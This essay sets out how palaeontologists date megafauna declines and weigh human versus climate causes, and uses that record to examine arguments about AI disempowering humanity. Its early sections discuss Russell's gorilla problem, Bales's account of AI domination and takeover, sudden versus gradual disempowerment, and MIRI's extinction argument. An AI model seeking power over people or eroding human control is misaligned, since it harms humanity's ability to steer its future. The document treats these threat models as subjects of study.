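# The loss of large animals after human arrival, and what it suggests about AI disempowerment

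## What happened to the large animals, and why do people compare it with AI?

In the late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions, most of the world's largest land animals disappeared, mostly within the last 50,000 years. The late Quaternary covers roughly the last 130,000 years, which included a warm period, a long ice age, and the Holocene, the mild last 11,700 years in which farming and cities appeared. Megafauna means large animals. Palaeontologists usually set the cutoff at 45 kg, about the weight of a sheep, but some use 10 kg, which includes small antelopes and large monkeys, so extinction percentages depend on the cutoff.

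### The animals

Mammoths are the best known of the large animals that died out, but many others did too. The Americas lost giant ground sloths, giant armadillos, sabre-toothed cats, the dire wolf and the toxodonts, South American plant-eaters built somewhat like rhinoceroses. Australia lost a giant marsupial plant-eater, the meat-eating marsupial *Thylacoleo* and a huge flightless bird, the mihirung. Northern Eurasia lost several elephants and rhinoceroses and a giant deer. The elephant birds of Madagascar and the moa of New Zealand died out much later. Sub-Saharan Africa also lost an elephant species, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog, though people often think it kept all its large animals.

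Heavier species were more likely to go extinct. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of megaherbivore, meaning plant-eaters of 1,000 kg or more, and finds that only 11 survived to AD 1000. The survivors were three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two wild relatives of cattle. (The Sumatran rhinoceros also survives, but at 700–800 kg it is too light to be included.) The count may change as palaeontologists describe new species and remove invalid ones, though new finds have generally shown that earlier estimates of the losses were too low.

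Very few smaller mammals (1 to 9 kg) died out, and plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates were almost unaffected. The exceptions tended to be animals that depended on the large ones, such as scavenging birds and dung beetles. No other extinction in the last 66 million years was so strongly biased towards large animals, and Svenning and colleagues describe the resulting scarcity of large animals as unique on a timescale of at least 30 million years.

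The losses also varied widely by continent. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) counts the genera, or groups of closely related species, lost among mammals above 44 kg. Australia lost 14 of its 16 genera (88%), South America 50 of 60 (83%), North America 34 of 47 (72%), Eurasia 9 of 26 (35%) and Africa 10 of 48 (21%). These counts hide many species losses, because a genus counts as a survivor if even one of its species lives on. But they also include genera that vanished from a continent and survived elsewhere, as six of the North American ones did.

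### The spread of people

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and left Africa several times, but living people outside Africa owe almost all their ancestry to one late dispersal. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (Shipton, 2026) dates it to 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. A skull from Manot Cave in the Levant is about 55,000 years old. New kinds of small stone tool appear in India about 48,000 years ago, and people occupied caves in Sri Lanka by 47,000 to 44,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about when people reached Sahul, the single landmass that Australia and New Guinea then formed. Gandini, Almeida and colleagues analysed 2,456 mitochondrial genomes (DNA inherited through the maternal line) and concluded in *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul* (2025) that people had settled there by about 60,000 years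 ago. A rival chronology says 51,000 to 47,000. Estimates collected by Our World in Data for the rest of the world are 48,000 to 40,000 years ago for Europe, 20,000 to 12,000 for North America, 16,000 to 8,000 for South America, 10,000 to 4,000 for Madagascar and about 2,200 to 700 for New Zealand.

If people reached Sahul 60,000 years ago, they lived alongside Australia's giant animals for perhaps ten thousand years longer than the rival dates allow. That would weaken the case that the animals died out soon after people arrived.

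The losses roughly follow these dates. Large animals fared best in Africa, where humans evolved, and next best in Eurasia, where earlier human relatives had lived for a very long time. *No evidence that hominin dispersal across Eurasia was part of a wider turnover in mammal distributions* cites fossils from Dmanisi, in Georgia, as conclusive evidence that these relatives were in Eurasia by about 1.8 million years ago. Large animals fared worst in Australia and the Americas, where people were new. Researchers still disagree about how much of the loss people caused and how much a changing climate did, although Svenning and colleagues argue firmly that people were the main cause.

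### The gorilla problem

People who worry about artificial intelligence are drawn to this pattern, in which a clever newcomer arrives and the residents are ruined. The general comparison is usually called the gorilla problem, a name that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave it in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are.

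The argument is short without the gorilla comparison. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that people are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence. People will then face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. The essay also quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said he expected "the machines to take control" at some stage.

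Russell treats intelligence as a set of different abilities, although the comparison with apes can make it seem like a single quantity. Search engines, for example, have superb memory but can't plan, and chess programs have the opposite strengths. Russell concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence. An argument that uses the gorillas to predict that humans will suddenly lose power to AI therefore needs another reason to expect the change to be sudden.

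Russell was still explaining the comparison in December 2025, on The Diary Of CEO podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). By the following September, the essayist Mike Brock was objecting to podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine being the gorilla. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) traces the image to a 2015 radio interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Brock objects that the image depicts helplessness without explaining how it comes about. He says an argument would have to identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how doing it would give the machine power over people who may resist.

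This is a fair complaint, and more careful users of the image do add premises. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), for instance, first assumes that a system matches the smartest human in every domain, pursues a goal that almost everyone would reject, and cannot be corrected or shut down. It then uses Russell's gorillas to illustrate an argument that depends on those assumptions.

The extinct megafauna are somewhat more useful than the example of gorillas, whose present condition shows only the aftermath of a single case. The fossil record covers many separate human arrivals, on continents and islands, at dates tens of thousands of years apart, and it includes some evidence of what happened between arrival and extinction. It can therefore help show whether knowing that a more capable newcomer arrived is enough to predict what follows, and what else one has to know. It cannot show what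 an AI system will be able to do.

### Disempowerment and extinction

Russell's gorilla problem is that gorillas depend on human decisions for their survival. This would be true even if they never went extinct. The corresponding term for people is disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not humans go extinct.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes two senses of power. One party has "power over" another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, regardless of who else is around. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides who trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its good. Bales calls illegitimate power over others "domination". "Incapacitation"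 is a loss of "power to", in particular the power to build a good life with food, shelter and company.

Bales adds a collective form, disenfranchisement, in which humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world under one human dictator would not count, because a human would still be making those decisions. Disenfranchisement is the closest of Bales's terms to disempowerment as defined above.

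This distinction shows a gap in the quick version of the AI argument. Domination always has a victim, so if AI systems come to dominate people, people lose by definition. But one party can gain "power to" without anyone else losing. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and able to do more, and the patients can do more too. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. That reason concerns "power to", so it doesn't by itself show that humans will lose anything, and anyone who thinks they will has to explain how.

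Bales considers the possibility that AI systems might want control of people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Systems that are too weak could not take such control, while sufficiently strong systems would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Only systems in between, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, would have both the means and the motive. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, and concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment.

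The extinct animals suggest a different route. If people did cause the losses, they did it mainly through "power to", the capacity to hunt, burn and settle in one new country after another. Hunters did not govern ground sloths or mammoths or put them to work, and did not need to control the animals' behaviour to wipe them out. A newcomer can ruin the residents without wanting to rule them or needing their labour, so the upper edge of the Goldilocks zone is less reassuring than it first appears.

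Some large animals have survived under human power. The Indian aurochs, a wild ox, survived only as domesticated cattle, which are in no danger of extinction but have no say in what happens to them. The European bison population has grown more than 160-fold since the early 1960s. Svenning and colleagues attribute recoveries of this kind in Europe to greater tolerance by society, and the bison's future still depends on that tolerance. People elsewhere are less tolerant, and about 47% of living mammal species of 10 kg or more are vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered.

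Extinction and disenfranchisement are separate outcomes for humans, but they are connected. Extinction would normally end human influence, and Bales notes that disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against extinction, since many important decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity continues. A count of extinct species measures only extinction. Animals can lose most of their range, numbers and freedom of movement long before the last one dies, so a comparison based only on extinction dates will miss most of what disempowerment means.

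### Two models and two questions

People who expect AI to disempower humanity disagree about what it would look like. Some expect a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power in a short, distinct episode. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the usual argument that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to AI that far surpasses humans in economic, scientific and military ability, and that if anyone builds AI that capable with present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

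In gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described at length in 2025, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces people in economies, states and cultures. This doesn't require any AI system to seize power. Bales mentions in passing that AI might make the world so complex that humans can no longer understand it well enough to shape what happens.

The animal record bears on this disagreement because it shows established species meeting a newcomer, humans, with abilities of a new kind. Were those species displaced abruptly, or slowly and indirectly? And would they have seen it coming?

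Whether a decline counts as abrupt depends on the timescale. Ten thousand years is very short in a geological record that covers tens of millions of years, but it is also about four hundred human generations, far longer than people have kept written records. A decline that looks catastrophic to a geologist can therefore be too slow for any animal or hunter living through it to notice.

Mammoths could not track their own numbers, so it is more useful to ask whether a competent observer on the spot, without hindsight, could have found signs of the decline while there was still time to reverse it.

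## How can we tell when an animal population declined and when it died out?

A species can become scarce thousands of years before its last member dies, so its decline and its extinction need separate dates. Bones and sediment DNA show that an animal was present at a certain time. Fungal spores and the genomes of living animals give a rough idea of how many there were. Dates from any of these sources can be wrong by thousands of years, enough to make a slow decline look fast or the reverse.

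### Dating the remains

Living animals take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, with their food. After an animal dies, half of its remaining carbon-14 decays every 5,730 years, so a laboratory can work out a bone's age from the amount left in its collagen, the main protein in bone. After 50,000 years only about 0.2% remains, which is roughly the limit of radiocarbon dating. Near that limit, a trace of younger carbon can make a bone appear much younger than it is. If modern carbon made up 1% of the carbon in a 50,000-year-old sample, the bone would appear to be about 36,000 years old.

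Laboratories therefore clean the collagen first, but their methods differ. *Here we go again* compared cleaning methods on 13 bones more than 20,000 years old. Three gave younger dates when the laboratory left out ultrafiltration, a step that separates large collagen molecules from smaller ones. A badly cleaned bone can make a species seem to have survived long after it died out. Herrando-Pérez (2021), in *Bone need not remain an elephant in the room for radiocarbon dating*, surveyed 132 experts and found that more than 95% were wary of contamination, yet 52% left the choice of cleaning method to the laboratory.

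Luminescence dating reaches further back than radiocarbon dating. Buried mineral grains slowly store energy from natural radiation, and sunlight releases it, so the stored energy shows how long a grain has been in the dark. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart, Peters and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the techniques that have extended extinction timelines past the radiocarbon limit. The method matters most in Australia, where people may have arrived 60,000 years ago. However, it dates the sediment rather than the bone, and a bone can wash out of an old layer into a younger one. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* therefore left out any date that came from material above or below the fossil.

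### Why the youngest fossil is not the last animal

Very few animals become fossils, and people find only some of those. The last appearance date of a species, which is the age of its youngest known remains, is therefore almost always earlier than its extinction. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect, which Philip Signor and Jere Lipps described in 1982. It can make a sudden extinction look gradual. If ten species died out in the same year, the ones that rarely fossilise would tend to have the earliest last appearance dates, so they would seem to have died out first. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) allows for this by estimating the bias separately for each species, based on how often that species appears in the fossil record.

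David Strauss and Peter Sadler published a formula in 1989 for how long a species might have survived after its youngest known date. If there are n dates, and R years separate the oldest from the youngest, then at confidence level C the extinction came no more than r years after the youngest date, where

r = R × [(1 − C)^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1]

If ten dated bones span 20,000 years, the 95% confidence interval for the extinction date extends 20,000 × (0.05^(−1/9) − 1), or about 7,900 years, past the youngest bone. If that bone is 13,000 years old, the species could have died out at any time between then and about 5,100 years ago.

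The formula comes from supposing that the species lasted r years beyond its youngest date. The nine dates after the oldest one could then have fallen anywhere in a period of 20,000 + r years, and the chance that all nine fell in the first 20,000 is [20,000 / (20,000 + r)]^9, which is 5% when r is 7,900. That is an outer limit, and the best estimate of the gap is much shorter, about 2,200 years. More dates lower the limit: over the same span, it would be about 22,300 years with five dates and about 600 with a hundred.

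All this assumes uniform preservation, meaning that a datable bone is equally likely to come from any year of the species' existence, which is rarely true. A dwindling species leaves fewer bones, so it may have survived past the calculated limit. But younger bones have had less time to decay, so the youngest find tends to be closer to the extinction.

The choice of formula can also matter. *Retreat and extinction of the Late Pleistocene cave bear* applied seven methods to 207 dates, and nearly all of them placed the extinction around 25,000 years ago. But one method, which extrapolates from the gap between the two youngest dates, gave a limit of either 25,474 or 9,462 years ago, depending on which of two laboratory dates was used for a single specimen.

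### How few dates can mislead

Dates for human arrival have the opposite problem, because the oldest campsite found is almost certainly younger than the first one people made. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated the two errors together. In the model, 100 people arrive among 100,000 large herbivores 13,500 years ago, multiply by up to 1% a year and hunt the animals to extinction in 514 years. After allowing for the decay of older material, Surovell drew 30 random dates from the animals' remains and 30 from the human sites.

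In Surovell's model, the youngest bone was typically only 58 years older than the extinction, because the population collapsed quickly and left many bones from shortly before the end. The oldest site was typically 486 years younger than people's arrival, because there were few settlers at first. As a result, in more than half of the runs the animals seemed to have vanished before people came, although the two had lived alongside each other for five centuries. Surovell built hunting into the model, so it can't show that hunting caused any real extinction. But if the last known bone is a few centuries older than the first known campsite, that doesn't prove people played no part in the extinction.

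A slow decline can be harder to date. Suppose a species leaves an average of one datable bone every 500 years while it is common, and its numbers then halve every 500 years for 5,000 years. It has about a 70% chance of leaving no bones from the last 4,000 years of that decline. If that happens, the fossils will stop early and the decline will look sudden.

Having only a few dates for each species can also make extinctions at different times look simultaneous. Suppose one species died out 14,000 years ago and another 11,000 years ago, and each has ten dates spanning 20,000 years. The period in which each species could have died out is then about 7,900 years long, and the two periods will usually overlap. Overlapping periods are compatible with a single extinction event but aren't evidence for one.

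Real collections of dates also contain errors that can make a species seem to have survived later than it did. Surovell compared the model with six sets of dates, including those for Australia's giant mihirung and New Zealand's moa. All six peak shortly before the apparent extinction, as the model predicts, but all have a tail of younger dates that the model lacks. Surovell attributes the tails partly to contamination. The tail for the Eurasian giant deer runs more than 5,000 years past the peak, and those deer may really have survived that long.

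### Counting spores from dung

Because bones are so scarce, some researchers look for traces of dung. *Sporormiella* is a fungus that grows mainly on the dung of plant-eating animals. Animals swallow its spores with the plants they eat, and the fungus grows again on their dung. Some spores settle with pollen in lakes and bogs, so a core of the mud records how much dung large herbivores left nearby. *Bison grazing intensity predicts the abundance of the dung fungus proxy Sporormiella* (Gill, McLauchlan and Williams, 2012) confirmed the link with living bison on the Konza Prairie in Kansas.

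The spores reflect the abundance of all large herbivores together, so they can't show when a particular species died out. They can reveal functional extinction, when a species survives but is too rare to affect the ecosystem as it once did. This may happen centuries before the species dies out. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* describes one reconstruction in which the spores date the collapse to early in the first millennium AD, and the last fossils date the extinction to near the end of that millennium.

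Researchers usually count the spores of dung fungi alongside pollen. Under a 1987 proposal, a fall below 2% of the pollen total marks functional extinction. Perrotti and Van Asperen, in *Dung fungi as a proxy for megaherbivores*, doubt that one threshold can work everywhere. A typical count covers 200 to 400 pollen grains, so 2% is only four to eight spores, and a fall from eight to four could be due to chance. The percentage also drops when trees produce more pollen, even if the number of animals hasn't changed. At Page-Ladson in Florida, the spores never exceeded 2%, even though people and large herbivores apparently shared the area for about 2,000 years.

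The absence of spores is even weaker evidence that large animals were absent. At a site in the French Alps, mud from a former lake contains abundant dung beetles but almost no dung-fungus spores. Most spores land within 100 metres of the dung, so a single core may also miss herds that lived elsewhere in the region.

Some of these faults can be corrected. In *Using dung fungi to interpret decline and extinction of megaherbivores*, Johnson, Rule and colleagues recommend comparing cores from different places and measuring how fast spores accumulated instead of their number relative to pollen. They also compare fungi that grow only on dung with fungi that also grow on other things. If both groups decline together, the cause may be a change in how the mud collects spores.

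None of this helps if part of the mud is missing. In a core described in *Sediment Cores from White Pond, South Carolina, contain a Platinum Anomaly*, the centimetre just above the spore minimum covers about 2,350 years. Even a change that took two thousand years would look like a single step there.

### DNA in sediment

An animal leaves one skeleton but sheds DNA every day, and cold ground can preserve some of that DNA for thousands of years. Sediment may therefore contain evidence of a sparse population whose bones no one has found. In 2021 Yucheng Wang and colleagues reported mammoth DNA in Arctic sediments 4,600 to 7,000 years younger than the most recent mammoth fossils from mainland Eurasia and North America. They concluded that mammoths survived on both continents well into the Holocene.

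*When did mammoths go extinct?* (Miller and Simpson, 2022) offered another explanation. Remains can lie on frozen ground for millennia and release DNA as they decay. Caribou antlers have lasted more than 3,000 years on the tundra, and elephant seal remains near the Antarctic coast have lasted more than 5,000. Laboratories can date the sediment layer but not the DNA in it, so they can't easily tell whether the DNA came from a live mammoth or an old carcass.

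Wang, Prohaska and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to: When did mammoths go extinct?*, argued that old carcasses would have left DNA more widely. They had found mammoth DNA in only 23 of 192 Holocene samples, usually in particular layers separated by layers with none. The area with mammoth DNA also shrank over time along with the mammoths' cold grassland habitat, and their genetic variety fell until only one lineage remained. These patterns fit a population that was dying out better than DNA leaking at random from old carcasses.

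Seeber, Batke and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes of Pleistocene megafauna retrieved from recent sediment layers*, showed that DNA in sediment can give a strong false signal that an extinct animal was still alive. They found abundant mammoth DNA in 22 of 23 samples from a Siberian lake core whose mud had settled over the past few centuries. A plant fragment in the same core was about 8,700 years old, which suggests that thawing permafrost had carried ancient material into the lake. DNA from a second lake, about 5 km away, gave a similar result.

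However, the false signal ran through almost the whole core. Wang and colleagues had looked for this smearing in their own samples and found none, so late survival on the mainland remains plausible. But Seeber and colleagues warn that the same error would be much harder to spot in older sediment, where no one can be sure in advance that the animals were already gone.

### Population histories in living genomes

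The genome of a single living animal also holds clues to the past size of its population. An animal inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent. Corresponding stretches of the two sets descend from a single ancestral copy, and the number of differences between them shows roughly how long ago that copy existed. In a small population, that ancestral copy is likely to be recent. The chance that two copies descend from the same copy in the previous generation is 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would have the same pattern of inheritance.

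A method called PSMC (pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent) infers these meeting times along the whole genome and uses them to estimate N in each period. Researchers then convert generations into years, using estimates of the species' mutation rate and generation time.

In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023), Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues applied PSMC to 139 surviving species. The smallest was a 22 kg kangaroo, and the median weight was 120 kg. Effective population size declined in 126 of the 139 species (91%), even though the loss of competitors might have let the survivors multiply. Heavier species declined faster. Only the springbok, an African antelope, showed a rising trend, and it was too slight to distinguish from no change.

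The 91% refers to each species' whole genetic record, which covers the last 2.58 million years for most species. But the steep part of the decline began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, depending on the region, and about 50,000 years ago in the global average. In the global model, populations shrank by about 3% between one million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89% after that.

Bergman and colleagues then tested whether climate could explain the fall. They fitted each species' numbers to temperature and rainfall from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago, and used the fit to predict later numbers. The predictions were accurate until about 75,000 years ago and then became steadily worse. The best of the 32 models they compared used only the date of human arrival, with a decline that began then and gradually sped up.

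This counts against climate as the main cause, but the test was coarse. The climate models used only annual averages of temperature and rainfall, and the population estimates were too imprecise to show the effect of an episode such as the Younger Dryas, a cold spell from 12,900 to 11,300 years ago. In the Americas, the decline also began before people are known to have arrived. Bergman and colleagues suggest that the climate was already cooling or that people came earlier than the accepted dates.

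Bergman and colleagues estimate that megafauna abundance, biomass and energy turnover (the energy the animals use each day) have fallen by 92–95%. They converted effective population sizes into head counts and added species they had no genomes for, including 197 extinct ones. The total fell from about 1.1 billion animals to about 80 million. The starting point is an average for 742,000 to 100,000 years ago and the end point is modern wildlife counts, although they describe the fall as happening over the past 50,000 years. The figure therefore includes the damage of recent centuries and can't serve as an estimate of the decline prehistoric people caused. The head counts are also very uncertain. When the team recalibrated the counts with historical estimates for bison and African elephants, the ancient total rose to about 95 billion.

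PSMC is poor at dating population changes. *SwarmGenomics*, a guide to genome analysis, gives PSMC's most accurate range as 20,000 to 3 million years ago, because too few mutations have built up in the last 20,000 years to track changes more recent than that. That range excludes the period when people spread through most of the Americas. Even within the range, each estimate averages population size over a long window, so a 500-year crash and a 10,000-year decline can look alike.

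Population structure can also mimic a decline. If a species keeps the same total numbers but lives in separate herds that seldom interbreed, two gene copies from one herd will often share a recent ancestor, as they would in a small population. Copies whose ancestors came from different herds will share a much older one. PSMC will then indicate a large population long ago and a small one recently, even though the species' numbers never fell.

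Bergman and colleagues reply that such varied species are unlikely to have split up in the same way at the same time. This is a good argument against coincidence, but a weaker one against a bias in the method that affects many genomes alike. *The genome of a globally invasive passerine, the common myna, Acridotheres tristis* gives a reason to suspect such a bias. Mynas from invasive populations, which had recently passed through very low numbers, appeared to have had a much larger population boom about 60,000 years ago than mynas from the native range, even though the ancestors of both groups presumably lived in the same region at that time.

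Some of the large mammals went through similar population crashes. Père David's deer, which has one of the steepest declines among the 139 species, survived only in captivity in the early twentieth century. The genomes are therefore better evidence that most surviving species declined than that they began declining about 50,000 years ago.

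## Did people or climate cause the losses?

In the nineteenth century, some naturalists blamed hunters for the losses and others blamed a changing climate, but they had no reliable dates. In the mid-1960s the palaeoecologist Paul Martin used new radiocarbon dates to argue for overkill, the hypothesis that human hunting was the main cause of the megafauna extinctions. Martin thought that large animals had disappeared soon after skilled hunters arrived, first in North America and then on other continents and islands. In the blitzkrieg model, the most extreme version of overkill, hunters wiped out their prey within a few centuries of reaching each area.

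Most researchers now blame people, climate or both. A few have proposed a comet impact, but Svenning and colleagues reject any single-event explanation because the losses were spread over tens of thousands of years.

### The case for people

The large animals had lived through many ice ages. For about a million years, ice sheets have grown and shrunk in cycles of roughly 100,000 years. Several earlier glaciations were colder than the last one or had larger ice sheets, and abrupt swings in temperature go back at least 1.5 million years. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. They disappeared from both only around the end of the last ice age. Earlier climate changes did kill off species, including trees in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic and Mediterranean, but those losses weren't concentrated among large animals.

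The dates are also hard to explain by climate. Most of Australia's extinctions happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand's moa died out only about 600 years ago. Climate varies from place to place, so a different change could have caused the losses in each region, but only if each change came close to the arrival or growth of a human population and caused extinctions that larger earlier changes had not.

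Hunting would explain why size mattered so much, since large animals breed slowly and can't quickly make up for extra deaths. A changing climate should be hardest on species with narrow needs, but many of the lost animals were flexible. *Notiomastodon*, a South American relative of the elephants, ate grass in some places and leaves and twigs in others. Of 134 extinct land mammals of 100 kg or more, very few lived in the cold north like the woolly mammoth, and the rest lived in temperate or tropical places.

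Svenning and colleagues add that horses, which had died out in North America, did well there when people brought them back. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows that horses can live in North America's present climate, but not that they could have coped with the changes at the end of the ice age.

### Two global tests

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared the human and climate explanations geographically. They divided the mainland into 229 countries or parts of countries and calculated the share of mammal species weighing 10 kg or more that disappeared from each between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They counted 177 lost species, including those that disappeared from one continent but survived on another.

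One study sorted regions by human history into sub-Saharan Africa, the parts of Eurasia that earlier kinds of human had occupied or could reach, and the places where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, chiefly Australia and the Americas. This division accounted for 64% of the variation in losses. The best combination of temperature and rainfall change accounted for 20%, and adding it to these groups improved the fit only slightly. No part of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, while Uruguay lost 78%. California lost 53%, although its climate had been fairly stable.

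Losses were linked to climate only in Eurasia, where regions with larger temperature changes tended to lose more species. Sandom and colleagues suggest that people may explain this link too. Cold had kept earlier humans out of the far north, so large animals had a partial refuge there until *Homo sapiens* arrived. They also argue against the idea that climate weakened the animals and hunters then wiped them out. If that had happened, the link with climate should have been strongest where people were newest, but they found no link there.

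The 64% is less decisive than it looks. Neighbouring countries share animals and history, so they aren't separate tests. Sandom and colleagues corrected for this, but their human map still has only three categories, roughly Africa, Eurasia and everywhere else. Anything else that set Australia and the Americas apart, such as their long isolation, would fit the map about as well. But the test considers only whether a species vanished at some point in a 131,000-year period, so the dating errors that affect most work on these extinctions matter little here.

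*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* looked at when species died out rather than where. It covers all 351 mammal species, large and small, known to have died out in the last 126,000 years. The researchers simulated extinctions at a rate that rose and fell with human population density, and the simulated losses matched the real ones with 96% accuracy. Accuracy was 64% when the rate followed global temperature and 60% when it followed the speed of temperature change. Neither was a statistically significant improvement on the 59% from a model with a constant extinction rate.

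This test favours people partly because human numbers and the count of extinct species both grew slowly and then very fast, while temperature went up and down. Almost anything else that grew in the same way would have scored well. A global average also hides the regional droughts and vegetation changes that supporters of a climatic explanation have in mind. The result still counts against the idea that worldwide warming or cooling determined the rate of extinction. The researchers say that the real causes must be more complex than any single variable.

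### The case for climate

The case that climate caused the losses is strongest in the far north. As the last ice age ended, warmer and wetter conditions turned much of the dry grassland where mammoths grazed into forest, shrubs and bog. In 2011 Eline Lorenzen and colleagues combined ancient DNA, fossils and climate models to study six northern species. They concluded that climate alone could explain the loss of the woolly rhinoceros and of Eurasia's musk oxen, while both climate and people had harmed the steppe bison and the wild horse. Daniel Mann and colleagues have linked the losses in Arctic Alaska to the spread of wetlands. If such studies are right, each species' loss needs a separate explanation, because species differed in their needs and histories.

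Svenning and colleagues reply that nearly all species shift their ranges when the climate changes, including the ones that survived. They cite DNA in Yukon sediment that shows large animals declining steeply between 21,000 and 14,500 years ago, before the grassland disappeared, so the loss of grassland can't have started the decline. But most of the decline also came before the earliest widely accepted camps in the region, which are about 14,000 years old, so the Yukon evidence is a problem for a simple hunting explanation too.

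Those who blame people for the losses have a better reply to studies that map where the climate suited a species. Researchers calibrate these maps with fossils from places where the animals lived. If hunting had already reduced mammoth numbers in milder country, most fossils from that time would come from cold places, and researchers would wrongly conclude that mammoths needed cold.

In 2021, Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt published a direct test of whether people or climate caused the losses in North America. They used the number of dated remains from each period as a rough guide to how many animals and people there were, and allowed for uncertainty in the dates. They found that large animals became scarcer when the temperature fell, but found no consistent link with human numbers, and concluded that climate was the more likely cause. Two years later, Rhys Lemoine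 and colleagues did a global analysis and blamed people. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, cites both as recent, sophisticated studies with opposite conclusions.

The 2021 test assumes that more people meant more pressure on the animals. But if the first few hunters did most of the damage, their population would have been too small to detect, and the animals would already have been scarce by the time the human population grew. Fungal spores from eastern North America also show that large plant-eaters were declining before the Younger Dryas, so that cold spell can't have started the decline there.

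Those who attribute Australia's losses to climate point to a drying trend that began about 400,000 years ago and may have passed a critical point during the last ice age. Sandom and colleagues counter with a detailed record from the north-east of the continent. In that record, large animal populations collapsed while the climate was stable, thousands of years after the dry episodes. The collapse came after people arrived and before the vegetation changed.

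### An island without hunters

Mammoths died out on St Paul Island, in the Bering Sea, with no people present. Rising seas cut the island off from Alaska about 14,000 years ago, and the first people known to have reached it landed in 1787. In 2016 Russell Graham and colleagues dated the extinction to about 5,600 years ago, using mammoth bones as well as mammoth DNA and dung-fungus spores from a lake core. The core also showed that the lake had become shallower and its water quality had declined. By the time the mammoths died out, the sea had covered most of the island and the climate had become drier. The team concluded that the mammoths had run out of fresh water.

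The St Paul extinction shows that climate and rising seas could kill off a mammoth population without human involvement. But those mammoths had survived the warming at the end of the ice age, which is usually blamed for the mainland losses, by about 6,000 years. They died out only when the island was small and dry and they couldn't leave, whereas mainland mammoths could have walked to another river. The island is therefore poor evidence that climate alone could have killed off the large animals of two continents, though it fits a mixed explanation well. Hunters could have confined the mainland animals to small pockets of land where a drought then killed the rest, or climate could have confined them first, leaving few enough for hunters to kill off.

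### Too few kill sites?

The most persistent objection to overkill comes from archaeologists. In 2002 Donald Grayson and David Meltzer reviewed 76 North American sites where Clovis people had supposedly killed or butchered now-extinct animals. The Clovis culture dates to about 13,000 years ago and is known for its large stone spear points. Grayson and Meltzer found the evidence convincing at only 14 sites, 12 with mammoths and two with mastodons, another extinct relative of the elephants. They found no good evidence that Clovis people had killed any of the horses, camels, ground sloths or dozens of other kinds of animal that also disappeared.

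Defenders of overkill say we should expect to find few kill sites even if hunting caused the extinctions. Suppose people in some region hunted mammoths for 500 years and bison for 12,000. If they killed both at the same rate, they would leave 24 bison kills for every mammoth kill, and the mammoth bones would have had longer to decay. Stewart and colleagues report that after decades of such calculations, archaeologists still disagree on how many kill sites overkill would require.

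The reply explains why kill sites are rare, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. That evidence is also much scarcer in some places than in others. South America has kill sites for a wide range of extinct animals, including giant ground sloths, giant armadillos, horses and bears. Australia and New Guinea have none, although the extinctions there were the most severe of any continent.

### What the first Americans ate

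University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* describes a large July 2026 study that looked at whole diets instead of counting kills. Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues examined animal bones from 50 early sites of three cultures: the first people of Alaska and the Yukon, the Clovis people, and the makers of Fishtail points, South American spear points similar to Clovis ones. To estimate how much food each species provided, they multiplied the number of animals by the food one animal would yield. They then compared the results with how common each species should have been in the surrounding area.

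The researchers concluded that 83–88% of these people's food came from very large plant-eaters such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. Those animals were rare in the landscape but dominated the bones at the sites, while rabbits, which must have been common, hardly appeared. The tools were consistent with this diet, as the researchers found spear points and butchering tools but no equipment for fishing or preparing plants.

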